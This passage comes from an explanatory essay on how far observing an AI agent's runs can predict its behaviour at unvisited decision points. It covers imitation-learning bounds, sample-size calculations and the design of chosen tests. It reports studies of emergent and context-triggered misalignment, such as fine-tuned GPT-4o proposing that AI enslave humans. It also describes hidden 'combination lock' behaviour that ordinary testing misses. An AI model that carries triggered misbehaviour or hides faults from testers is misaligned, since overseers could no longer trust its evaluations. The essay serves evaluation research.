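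This loss occurs because a different policy takes over. If the agent that produced the runs continues under the same conditions, its average reward stays the same because it does not have to guess its own policy. The imitation result matters when someone builds a substitute from the runs, such as a small model trained to copy a larger one. It also matters for updates, because an updated agent that repeats every recorded choice could still follow any policy compatible with the runs.

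### Knowing the environment and asking the expert

A learner that knows how the environment works can look for a way back after a mistake. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) compare this to a driver who has left the road and must know which movements lead back to it.

*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. An expert always takes the same action, which leads to a random state within a group, but the records cover only some of those states. Behaviour cloning has no guidance in an unrecorded state. A learner with a simulator can discover that the expert's usual action is likely to lead back to a recorded one.

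Rajaraman and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that splits the records in half. It copies every choice in the first half. It uses the second half to estimate how often the expert reaches each state and takes each action after leaving the states that the first half covers. Among the policies compatible with the first half, it then picks the one that best reproduces those frequencies.

The expected loss is at most of order SH^(3/2)/N. For a task of 100 steps, this bound is a tenth of SH²/N, ignoring constant factors. The 2021 paper proves that no method can lower the exponent of H further in general.

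Rajaraman and colleagues show that the worst-case loss is still of order SH²/N if the learner, instead of having records, performs the task N times and can ask what the expert would do in each state it reaches. In the environment with the trap, a learner that ignores the expert's advice falls in and learns nothing more from that run. The best it can do is follow the advice at every step, which gives it the same information as N recorded runs, so it still won't know what to do at the decision points it didn't happen to reach.

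This result depends on mistakes being irreversible. Foster and colleagues measure this with recoverability, the most the expert could lose by taking one wrong action and then continuing as usual. In the trap environment, recoverability is close to H. When it is a small constant, asking for advice can reduce the loss from order H² to order H, even if the expert has a separate rule for every step, because the learner can make mistakes, see where they lead, and ask what to do there.

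Asking the expert can also help if the learner deliberately leaves the expert's usual route. Foster and colleagues construct an environment with a state that the expert never visits, but where the expert's choice would reveal which of two policies it follows. A learner that goes there and asks what the expert would do can identify the policy after very few runs.

### Why longer tasks need not cost more

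Foster and colleagues also show that the loss need not increase with the length of the task. A copy and a deterministic expert make identical choices until the first decision where they differ, so the probability that they ever differ is the same whichever of them performs the task. If a run can earn at most R in total, the copy loses at most R in a run where they differ. The average loss is therefore at most R times the probability that they differ.

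The calculation behind the rule of three also limits this probability. If a deterministic policy would part from the expert in a share q of the expert's runs, it fits N recorded runs with probability (1 − q)^N. Suppose the policy class contains M policies. The probability that at least one policy this bad fits the records is then at most M(1 − q)^N. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

q = (ln M + 3)/N.

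With one candidate policy, this is the rule of three. With more candidates, the observer must also allow for the logarithm of their number. Foster and colleagues prove that, for a given level of confidence, the loss is at most of order R × log M / N, a bound that does not include the horizon H.

This does not contradict the SH²/N result, because the two make different assumptions about rewards and policies. The table shows the order of the guaranteed loss in each case, leaving out a factor of log A.

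| Policies in the class | Total reward of at most 1 per run | Reward of up to 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule at every step | S/N | SH/N |
| Separate rule for each step | SH/N | SH²/N |

Rajaraman and colleagues' result is in the bottom right. Limiting the total reward to 1 removes one factor of H. In the trap example, the loss then becomes a share of the total reward, which roughly doubled from 8.8% with 100 steps to 16.4% with 200, instead of quadrupling.

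Using the same rule at every step removes the other factor of H, because what the learner sees at one step applies to every step. The 999 runs of 100 steps contain 99,900 decisions, and each rare state appears in about 100 of them. The records almost certainly include every state except the trap, so the learner loses nothing.

In the upper row, the loss can still grow with H when there is a reward at every step. Foster and colleagues prove that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. In an environment with two states and two candidate policies, they show that no learner can guarantee a loss below order H/N, even if it can ask the expert.

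Their results also require the class to contain the expert's policy. If every policy in the class would choose wrongly in at least a small share ε of the expert's decisions, the loss from the simplest form of behaviour cloning can include a term of order RHε, which again depends on the horizon H. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later method for experts outside the class. Its guarantee depends on how far outside they are, measured by the Hellinger distance between probability distributions.

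Experts that randomise their actions are harder to copy. In general, their imitator's loss falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. With a reward at every step, the learner may need on the order of H² runs even when there are only two candidate policies.

Foster and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, with horizons of 50 to 500 steps. In both tasks, the expert used the same rule at every step. For a given number of recorded runs, the share of the reward that the copy lost did not grow significantly with the horizon. But when the task was closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences led to larger losses. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert needing a more complex policy for longer sequences, which increases log M.

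A language-model agent uses the same network at every step, so the upper row of the table probably describes it better. But a longer task may require a more complex policy, as in the brackets example. Whether unseen decision points matter more as tasks get longer therefore depends on how large a policy class the observer has to consider.

### Experts that make mistakes

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that long tasks can be much harder to learn from recorded runs if the expert sometimes takes a wrong action by accident. The learner's goal is to do as well as the expert would without these accidents. Once the accident rate exceeds roughly 1/H, where H is the task length, the number of recorded runs the learner needs grows exponentially with H in the worst case.

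If accidents are irreversible, only accident-free runs show the later part of the task, and these quickly become rare as the task gets longer. With an accident rate of 5% per step, about one run in 170 gets through 100 steps without an accident, and about one in 28,500 gets through 200.

Asking the expert does help here. If the learner performs the task itself and asks for advice in the states it reaches, the number of runs it needs grows only polynomially with H. The advice still contains errors, but they no longer determine where the run goes next. This is consistent with Rajaraman and colleagues' result, because their expert makes no accidental errors and its recorded runs already follow the route the learner needs to know.

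Sriraman and colleagues tested their method on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. The method performed about as well as copying recorded answers when the expert made few errors, and much better when errors were common. These experiments are preliminary, and most of the theory assumes that the learner knows how often the accidents happen and what form they take.

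*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) considers a learner that can practise in the environment but cannot ask the expert questions. The paper's lower bound on the number of demonstrations is of the same order as Foster and colleagues', which suggests that practice does not remove the need for demonstrations.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) deals with continuous control, where an action is a quantity such as a force. It argues informally that the horizon may matter in general, because a policy fitted to the expert's runs is guaranteed to match the expert only near those runs.

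### Beliefs that experience never corrects

In games, a decision point can stay unvisited because players are wrong about what would happen there. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) study players who each choose the best strategy given their beliefs about the others. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best response to what the others would actually do. In a self-confirming equilibrium, players' beliefs have to be correct only about play that occurs, so they can stay wrong about unvisited decision points indefinitely because nothing they see contradicts them.

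Suppose two partners will each earn 1 if they finish a job together. Either can instead call in an arbiter, who would award 3 to one of them and nothing to the other. Each believes the arbiter would favour the other, so neither calls, but at least one of them is wrong. Even if the arbiter tossed a coin, either partner could expect 1.5 by calling.

This outcome is impossible in a Nash equilibrium, because at least one partner would gain by calling, whatever the arbiter's policy actually is. But the partners could finish a thousand jobs together without learning anything about that policy.

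The office robot's owner could be in a similar position. An owner who believes the robot would get in people's way will run it only when the office is empty, and will never find out whether the belief is true. An owner who wrongly believes the robot works well around people is more likely to discover the mistake, because that owner will run it while people are there.

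## How far do assumptions about the agent shrink the compatible set?

The formula A^(D−V) applies when the choice at each decision point is unrelated to the choices at the others. This was true of Michie's MENACE, which had a separate matchbox for each position, but it isn't true of most modern agents. Training adjusts one set of internal settings that produces all of the agent's choices, so choices in different situations tend to follow common rules. An observer can account for this by assuming a smaller policy class. This may shrink the compatible set enormously, but any prediction about unvisited decision points is only as reliable as the assumption.

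### One rule for many states

The office robot has ten yes-or-no features, which give 1,024 states, and two actions. If its choice depends only on whether mail has arrived, there are four possible policies, because it makes one choice when there is mail and one when there isn't. Seeing it act once with mail and once without is then enough to determine its action in all 1,024 states, since each observation covers 512 of them.

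An observer who assumes that the robot responds to at most one feature, without knowing which, must consider 22 policies. Two of them ignore every feature, and each of the ten features adds two more. Suppose the robot took the same action in all 100 visited states, the office was always empty, and each of the other nine features took both values. Only two of the 22 policies fit, compared with 2^924 without the assumption. One always takes the observed action, and the other takes it only when the office is empty. They disagree in all 512 states where someone is present, so the owner still can't predict what the robot will do during office hours.

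### How many decisions are enough

For any finite class of policies, an observer can calculate how many observed decisions are enough to guarantee that every compatible policy predicts well. Let |Π| be the number of policies in the class. Suppose the agent is deterministic, its policy is in the class, and the observer sees N decisions drawn independently from those the agent makes.

The earlier argument about whole runs applies equally to single decisions. The probability that any policy with an error rate above ε fits all N of them is at most |Π| × e^(−εN). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of being misled that the observer accepts, gives

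ε = (ln |Π| + ln(1/δ)) / N.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every compatible policy errs in at most this share of decisions. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) derives the same bound for classifiers, assuming that the class is finite and contains a rule that makes no errors.

The table gives the number of decisions needed for an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence.

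| Policy class | Policies | Independent decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Office robot, choice depends on at most one feature | 22 | 61 |
| Office robot, at most two features | 472 | 92 |
| Any class of 1,000 policies | 1,000 | 100 |
| Office robot, at most three features | 26,632 | 132 |
| All policies on 100 states with four actions | about 10^60 | 1,417 |
| Office robot, all policies on 1,024 states | about 10^308 | 7,128 |

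The number of states affects the bound only through the size of the policy class. For a class of 1,000 policies, the bound is 100 decisions whether the environment has 100 states or a billion.

The guarantee covers only decisions from the same source as the sample, so the two policies that differ in what they do during office hours can both remain compatible with 61 decisions from an empty office.

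For unrestricted classes the bound is loose. When the agent is deterministic, a compatible policy can err only in states the sample missed, so its error is at most the missing mass. With 100 states, the earlier limit of S/(eN) brings the expected missing mass down to 10% after 368 decisions. (That is an average, whereas 1,417 decisions give 95% confidence.)

If the agent's policy might lie outside the class, the observer has to allow for policies that fit imperfectly. A bound in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) covers this case. If every policy gets equal weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ no policy's true error rate exceeds its error rate in the sample by more than

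√((ln |Π| + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)).

For 1,000 policies, reducing this margin to 0.1 takes 496 decisions, about five times as many as when the class contains the agent's policy.

A large class can also contain policies that differ very little. In Jia and colleagues' class of policies with a single special state, 924 policies were compatible with the robot's 100 ordinary actions, but any two of them differ in only two states. They show that a learner can find a near-best policy in such a class after a number of runs that grows polynomially with the horizon, regardless of the number of states. That learner chooses which policies to try, so the result does not apply directly to an observer with a fixed set of runs.

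### Why the steps of a run are not independent

Because each state in a run depends on the one before, an observer cannot treat a run of 1,000 steps as 1,000 independent decisions.

The calculation can badly understate the error, as it does in the environment with 10,000 states and a 99% chance of staying put. A run of 1,000 steps there visits about 11 states. Suppose the class contains 1,000 policies, and each of the 999 wrong ones disagrees with the agent in a random half of the states. A wrong policy matches the agent in all 11 visited states with probability 1/2,048, so there is nearly a 40% chance that at least one wrong policy fits the whole run. That policy would err half the time, but the formula with N = 1,000 gives an error of at most 1%.

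Separate runs are easier to use. Šošić and colleagues treat them as independent once the policy and environment are fixed, so an observer could pick one random decision from each run. A class of 1,000 policies would then need 100 runs. Treating each whole run as one sample, as Foster and colleagues do in their horizon-free results, gives a stronger conclusion from the same 100 runs. The observer can then say with 95% confidence that every compatible policy agrees with the agent at every step of about 90% of runs. With ten runs, the observer can conclude only that a compatible policy disagrees with the agent in at most 99% of runs, which is almost useless.

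### The limit set by a network's size

Jia and colleagues give a natural example of a restricted class, the set of policies that one neural network architecture can represent. A network with 10^9 weights (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in 16 bits, has 2^(1.6 × 10^10) possible settings. With the surrounding software fixed, each setting produces at most one deterministic policy, so the class contains at most that many policies. It may be much smaller, since different settings can produce the same policy.

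In the earlier example with two actions and two observations, there were 2^(2^H − 1) history-dependent policies. The exponent is about 8.6 billion for H = 33 decisions and 17.2 billion for H = 34. The second figure exceeds the network's 16 billion bits, so the doubly exponential growth must stop by H = 34. For a network a thousand times larger, it must stop by H = 44.

Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a class is small exactly when each of its members has a short description. Here the description is the list of weights, which is much shorter than a table of every possible history but still much longer than the record of a few runs.

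Ten runs of 34 decisions contain 340 choices between two actions, so they supply at most 340 bits about the agent. If the network could realise as many policies as its size allows, these runs would leave nearly all of the 16 billion bits unresolved. The finite-class bound would require about 110 billion independent decisions for an error of 10%. So if an observer can predict such an agent from a modest sample, training must favour some of the policies that the network can represent, because the network's size alone rules out too few.

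### Grouping similar states

Merging states, which means assuming that the agent follows the same rule in all the states of a group, can narrow the class further. In the 20 by 20 grid, merging cells into blocks cut the number of compatible policies from 10^217 to 10^48.

Šošić and colleagues assume that the agent has K local policies and follows one of them in each state, but they let the observer infer from the runs which states share a policy. For deterministic agents, this assumption alone may not reduce the count. With four actions, any policy sorts the states into at most four groups according to the action it takes, so all A^S policies remain possible if K is four or more. The reduction then comes from assumptions about which states share a policy.

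Šošić and colleagues consider several prior distributions over groupings. The simplest makes every grouping equally probable, which gives the observer no reason to connect an unvisited state with one visited state rather than another. Their spatial prior favours groupings that put nearby states together. Each pair of states in the same group multiplies the grouping's prior weight by

exp(β × f(d)),

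where d is the distance between the states, f is a function that falls with distance, and β sets the strength of the preference.

Suppose there are two groups, f is 1 for adjacent cells and 0 otherwise, and β is 1. An unvisited cell has three neighbours in the first group and one in the second. The odds that it belongs to the first group are e^3 to e^1, or about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. With β = 0, the same observed behaviour would give a probability of 50%.

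Šošić and colleagues give two reasons to expect nearby states to share a rule. An agent with limited senses cannot respond to arbitrarily small differences between states, and when the effects of actions change smoothly across an environment, the best action often does too. The second reason is weaker for an agent that may be far from optimal, and it fails where the environment changes abruptly, as beside a hole in the ice in FrozenLake.

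An observer can partly test a grouping of states by hiding some of the visited states and predicting the agent's choices there from its choices in the others. Good predictions are evidence that the grouping works among states like the visited ones, but not that it works elsewhere.

### Preferring simpler policies

Observers often prefer the simplest policy that fits, an application of Occam's razor. The finite-class bound can express this preference. Instead of dividing the risk δ equally among the policies, the observer gives each policy a share π, with the shares adding up to at most 1. The same argument then limits a compatible policy's error to

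(ln(1/π) + ln(1/δ)) / N.

If a policy takes k bits to describe, the observer can set π to 2^(−k), provided no complete description is the beginning of another. The first term becomes k × ln 2. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reaches the same expression by counting roughly 2^k functions of complexity k or less.

To guarantee an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, an observer must see 169 independent decisions for a policy with a 20-bit description and 6,962 for one with a 1,000-bit description. After 169 decisions, the guarantee covers every compatible policy of 20 bits or fewer, but the true policy could still be a longer one that also fits.

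Aaronson considers this kind of result surprisingly close to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, when the razor is understood as a preference for short descriptions. But the result requires an assumption about the distribution of observations, and the observer must decide what counts as short. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* measures a function's complexity with a compression method, whereas *Sharpening Occam's Razor* uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. The bound, as stated in *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, holds for any prior weights, so it would still be valid if an observer gave the most weight to a very complicated policy.

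All compatible deterministic policies fit the observed runs equally well, so the runs give no reason to prefer a simpler one. Any such reason has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how training works or experience with similar agents.

Even a strong preference for simplicity does little to rule out a rare exception. Suppose the office robot took its ordinary action in all 100 visited states, and the observer considers only policies with at most one exception. Specifying the exceptional state takes ten more bits, so each policy with an exception gets 1/1,024 of the weight of the policy without one. But 924 policies with an exception are compatible, one for each unvisited state, and their combined weight is 90% of the simpler policy's. The observer should therefore assign only about a 53% probability to the robot having no exception, even though the probability of an exception in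 any particular unvisited state is about 0.05%.

### Whether language-model agents act alike across tasks

How much a language-model agent's behaviour in one context reveals about its behaviour in another is partly an empirical question. An agent that randomises may act differently even in identical contexts. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) presented the same decisions repeatedly to 26 models from four vendors and found that consistency varied substantially.

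*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) compares an agent's runs on different tasks with its repeated runs on the same task. Banerjee and Raichura described 9,191 runs of six coding agents by 12 features, such as the run's length and the share of steps spent editing files. They used a classifier to predict from these features whether each run solved its task. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to each prediction and scored how similar these contributions were between runs. A score of 1 means the features contributed in the same proportions.

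| Agent | All runs compared | Runs of the same task compared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.766 | 0.564 |
| Llama 405B | 0.071 | 0.348 |
| Llama 70B | 0.065 | 0.305 |
| Llama 8B | 0.086 | 0.319 |

The Llama agents were moderately consistent when they repeated a task but had almost no common pattern across tasks. On this measure, watching one of them on some tasks would do little to help predict how it approaches others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as consistent across tasks as within them. The sixth agent, GPT-4o, had too few repeated tasks for a reliable comparison.

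The size of the difference between the Claude and Llama agents depends heavily on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54 across tasks, and the difference between the two families disappeared. The Llama agents also shared the same supporting software, which may have affected their behaviour. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025. Because the features summarise whole runs, even with a perfect score an observer would not know which action an agent takes in a given context.

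### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments that change a model's behaviour in one area provide more direct evidence that its choices are connected. Developers do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. In an unrestricted table of choices, changing the entries for programming questions would not affect the others.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, which they call emergent misalignment. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers, such as suggesting that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original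 model.

This may be partly because different kinds of bad behaviour rely on the same internal mechanisms. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that four unrelated subjects shared before any fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between tokens, by their contribution to misaligned behaviour. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tuned model it studied.

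The effect varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training data. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible change), the average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. They suggest that their fine-tuning method may have had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because it altered the attention mechanism in only 16 of the model's 64 layers.

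Domingues and colleagues also compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on a standard eight-question test. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of these differences might change if they repeated the training.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training could quickly reverse the effect, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared when they controlled for response length.

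### Contexts that only look similar

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that an observer can fail to infer a model's behaviour in one context from its behaviour in a similar one, even if the model's choices are connected. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. They then asked it general questions in two versions, one ordinary and one that mentioned the sea or fish.

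| Ordinary question | Misaligned answers | Variant | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| What to do when bored on a road trip | 0% | The same, on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| Which historical figures to invite to dinner | 0% | The same, for a seafood dinner | 1.4% |

An observer who saw only the ordinary questions might reasonably have put both versions in the same group.

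Training on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations had a similar result. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary conditions, but 22.3% of the time when Dubiński and colleagues told it to format its answers like code. They also trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. These models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled code. The experiments used single questions, so they do not measure how often such differences would appear in long agent runs.

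The model's internal activity may better indicate which contexts it treats alike. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. An observer with access to the network could try grouping contexts by such measurements, but Rao and colleagues found that some internal signs reported in earlier work did not consistently correlate with misaligned behaviour.

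## Can chosen tests rule out policies that ordinary runs leave open?

An observer can sometimes put an agent at an unvisited decision point and see what it does, rather than assume. The office robot's owner, for instance, could invite some people in. Choosing tests this way can greatly reduce the number of observations needed. In the earlier example with 1,000 states, 100,000 draws from the agent's ordinary behaviour missed about 361 states, while 1,000 chosen tests, one in each state, would miss none.

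There is still a limit on how quickly tests can narrow down the policies. A test with two possible outcomes divides the compatible set into two parts, and the larger part contains at least half of the policies. In the worst case the agent's policy is in that part, so the test has at best halved the set. After t tests there are at most 2^t different patterns of outcomes, so singling out one of M policies takes at least

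log2 M

tests in the worst case. If each test has A possible outcomes, the minimum is log M / log A. An unrestricted class contains A^D policies, which makes the minimum D, or one test at every decision point. However cleverly the observer chooses tests, none of the decision points can be left out.

Chosen tests help much more when the class of policies is restricted. Suppose a robot's battery gauge has levels from 1 to 127, and the robot returns to its charger when the level falls to some threshold between 0 and 127, which gives 128 possible policies. The owner recharges the robot every night, the level has never dropped below 80, and the robot has never gone back early. The 80 thresholds from 0 to 79 all fit, and more watching under this routine will not rule any of them out. If the owner sets the battery to level 40 and sees what the robot does, that one test rules out half of them. Seven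 such tests are enough to find the threshold.

The owner needs so few tests because each result determines which level to try next. If the owner had to choose all the levels in advance, they would have to test every level from 1 to 79, because neighbouring thresholds lead to different behaviour at only one level.

Sometimes no test can divide the set of policies evenly. There are 1,024 policies in the class where the robot takes its ordinary action in every state but one, so the halving bound gives a minimum of ten tests. But testing a state where the robot acts normally rules out only one policy, so finding the exception may take 1,023 tests, about a hundred times the minimum.

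### Settling one claim about a policy

An observer may not need to know the whole policy to check a particular claim about it. In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) examine the claim that a language model changes its answer when, and only when, the correct answer changes, using logic questions whose answers are true, false or unknown.

Each question has three versions, which are the original, one with an edit that changes the correct answer, and one with an edit that doesn't. There are six answer formats, one for each way of matching A, B and C to true, false and unknown. The tester can either have the model write a letter or compare the probabilities it gives to the three letters. That makes 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 possible tests for each question.

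Luo and colleagues consider seven deterministic policies. One satisfies the claim in all 36 tests. The other six fail, for example by sticking to the original answer, changing the answer after any edit, or working only in some formats. The table shows what happens as the observer adds more kinds of test.

| Tests included | Number of tests | Groups the tester can tell apart | Faulty policies that look correct |
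|---|---|---|---|
| Original question only | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Also the edit that changes the answer | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Also the harmless edit | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Also both ways of reading the answer | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Also all six formats | 36 | 7 | 0 |

Asking additional original questions in the same format would never separate the seven policies, because all seven answer them correctly. Even 24 tests can leave three faulty policies looking correct if the tester uses every format and both ways of reading the answer but leaves out the edit that changes the correct answer.

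Two well-chosen tests are enough to rule out every faulty policy on the list. One uses an edit that changes the correct answer and has the model answer with a letter, while the other uses a harmless edit and compares probabilities. To find such pairs, Luo and colleagues listed the tests in which each faulty policy differs from the correct one, then searched for the smallest set of tests that included at least one from every list. Twenty-six pairs work, and finding them does not require running a model.

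The two tests show whether the policy is the correct one, but they may not show which of the other six it is. Telling all seven apart would take at least three yes-or-no tests. The result also depends on which policies are listed. A model that fails only in a format outside the chosen pair could pass both tests, and real models can fail in ways nobody has listed.

Luo and colleagues also tested two real models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. In one comparison, the models answered 62.0% of the original questions correctly but got all three versions right in only 32.4% of cases, where getting the harmless edit right meant giving the same answer as before. Accuracy on the original questions was therefore a poor guide to whether the models responded properly to changes.

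Cherep and colleagues propose similar tests for agents. A shopping agent might recommend highly rated products whatever the customer wants, and still sell as many products as an agent that considers the customer's preferences. To tell the two apart, a tester can change the ratings while keeping the products the same, and see whether the recommendations change. Cherep and two of his colleagues had already helped build a system that makes such changes to real web pages before the agent sees them. They found that leading agents were much more sensitive than people to prices, ratings and nudges.

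### Machines with hidden memory

Researchers have worked out exactly what chosen tests can achieve for finite-state machines. Such a machine has a finite number of internal states. Each time it receives an input, it produces an output and either changes state or stays in the same one. If the machine is an agent, the inputs are its observations, the outputs are its actions, and the states are the possible contents of its memory. The tester chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but can't see the state.

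Edward Moore introduced this problem in a 1956 paper on "gedanken-experiments", or thought experiments, with machines. He showed that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the tester doesn't know how many internal states it might have. Suppose a tester gives a machine 1,000 inputs and records the outputs. Another machine could count its inputs, produce the same outputs for the first 1,000, and then do something different. Lee and Yannakakis write in *Conformance Testing* that a longer test may still fail to reach the "bad" part of the machine.

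This is a worst-case result. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can identify every machine with an unknown number of states, but a large part of them can be identified.

If the number of internal states has a known bound, only finitely many machines are possible. A machine with three internal states, two inputs and two outputs has six combinations of state and input. For each combination, it can move to any of three states and produce either output, so there are 6^6 = 46,656 possible machines for a given starting state, some of which behave identically. A tester can always find an experiment to separate the machines that behave differently.

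That experiment may be impractically long. In *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, Yannakakis describes a machine that works like a combination lock, doing nothing unusual until it receives one particular sequence of inputs. With ten inputs and a four-digit code, there are 10,000 possible machines. The halving bound is 14 tests, but each wrong code rules out only one machine, so the tester may need 9,999 attempts. Each extra digit makes the search ten times longer.

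Here the lock is part of the agent, so the tester has to find the inputs that lead to the unusual behaviour. In the earlier section, the agent had to find its way through a lock in the environment.

### Checking a machine against its design

Engineers often use conformance testing to check whether a finished machine follows a known design. This can be much easier than identifying an unknown machine, provided that faults haven't added any internal states.

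Suppose the tester can always reset the machine to its starting state. For each internal state in the design, the tester resets the machine, enters the inputs that should lead to that state, and then enters further inputs whose outputs would be different in any other state. The tester checks each move between states by making it and confirming where it led. Lee and Yannakakis give an example with three internal states, where entering a and then b produces the outputs 01, 11 or 00, depending on the state the machine was in. Not every machine has a single sequence like this, so the tester may need to reset the machine and try several.

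M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow developed this approach in the 1970s. For a machine with n internal states and p inputs, the length of the complete test is at most of order

p × n³.

With ten states and ten possible inputs, the test is about 10,000 inputs long, ignoring constant factors. Some machines need a test about this long, but Yannakakis notes that a much shorter one is enough for almost all designs. Its length is roughly proportional to the number of states times the number of possible inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

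If the finished machine could have k more internal states than the design, the test must be p^k times as long. In the same example, allowing for three extra states lengthens the test from about 10,000 inputs to 10 million, and allowing for six lengthens it to 10 billion. The extra states could form a combination lock, so the tester has to try every sequence that might open it.

*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager, 2024) shows that two standard test methods, Wp and HSI, detect more faults than their designers had proved. They can find faults that add a very large number of states, as long as those states are only a few inputs away from familiar situations. Three other prominent methods do not always have this property. The result is useful to a tester who expects mistakes close to ordinary use, but it does not help with finding a fault that only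 a long, specific sequence of inputs triggers.

Unlike many engineers, testers of AI agents can reliably reset the system they are testing by starting a new run with an empty context, as long as nothing else carries over. But a trained network rarely comes with a specification of the correct action in every situation. Its context window limits the number of internal states, but that limit can have thousands of digits, which is far too large for conformance testing.

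### What a counterexample adds

In 1987, Dana Angluin published a method for learning an unknown machine with the help of a teacher. The learner can try any sequence of inputs from the machine's starting state and see the outputs. It can also propose a complete description of the machine. If the description is wrong, the teacher gives a counterexample, a sequence of inputs for which the machine and the description produce different outputs.

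The learner groups input sequences by what the machine does afterwards. If two sequences lead to different outputs under the same further inputs, they must have left the machine in different internal states. The learner uses these groups to build the smallest machine that fits its observations. A counterexample then shows that at least one group contains sequences that lead to different states, so the learner splits it. If the machine has n distinguishable states, the learner proposes at most n − 1 wrong descriptions before it finds the right one.

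The total number of tests grows only polynomially with the size of the machine and the length of the counterexamples. In the combination lock example, the learner might first propose a machine that never does anything unusual. The teacher's counterexample would then have to contain the code, which saves the learner up to 9,999 attempts.

Without a teacher, the learner has to search for counterexamples. It could use conformance tests, but their length grows exponentially with the number of states the current description might be missing. It could instead compare its description with randomly sampled runs. If they all match, the description is probably right about most runs from the same source, but it may still be wrong about rare ones.

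A reported failure of an AI agent in use can serve as a counterexample. If somebody finds an input that makes the agent reveal a password, the developer learns that the earlier description of its policy was wrong and where to begin further tests. Failure reports are less useful than Angluin's teacher, however, because their absence does not show that the description is correct.

### Starting in the middle of a task

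In software, a tester can often save the state of an environment and return to it later, which avoids repeating the early part of a task. Opening the ten-step lock from the start with random actions took about a million attempts on average. By saving the state after each correct step, a tester can try the four actions one by one and open the lock in at most 40 attempts. The tester can then start the agent at each of the ten steps and see what it chooses.

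This is a major advantage over the learner in the worst-case result on expert advice. That learner could ask the expert only in states it reached by performing the task from the beginning.

A tester can also start many runs from one saved state, which is called branching. Suppose a task takes 250 steps and the tester wants to study the last 50. A hundred complete runs require 25,000 decisions, while a hundred branches from step 200 require 5,200, including the 200 needed to get there. If the agent randomises, branching also shows how often it takes each action from the saved state.

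If an agent responds to its history, the saved state must include its context and any notes it can read, as well as the files and programs it is using. Restoring the files but clearing the context creates a different decision point. A tester can't restore some things, such as an email that has already reached someone or a website that has since changed, so branching works best in a simulated or isolated environment.

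A tester could also write a history for the agent, or give it the beginning of another agent's run. The tester can then see what the agent does after a mistake it would almost never make itself. But an artificial history can contain actions or wording the agent would not have produced, and the agent may respond to those differences.

There are usually far too many decision points to test them all, so testers need a way to choose. They could use a coverage score such as AgentAssay's to find tools the agent has never used, or prioritize situations where a wrong action would be costly. The earlier situation that occurs in one run in 1,000 and can cost $10,000 should be tested before one that occurs in a tenth of runs and can cost $1, because it can cost an average of $10 per run rather than $0.10. A hundred ordinary runs would probably miss it, but a tester can start the agent there and observe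 its choice immediately.

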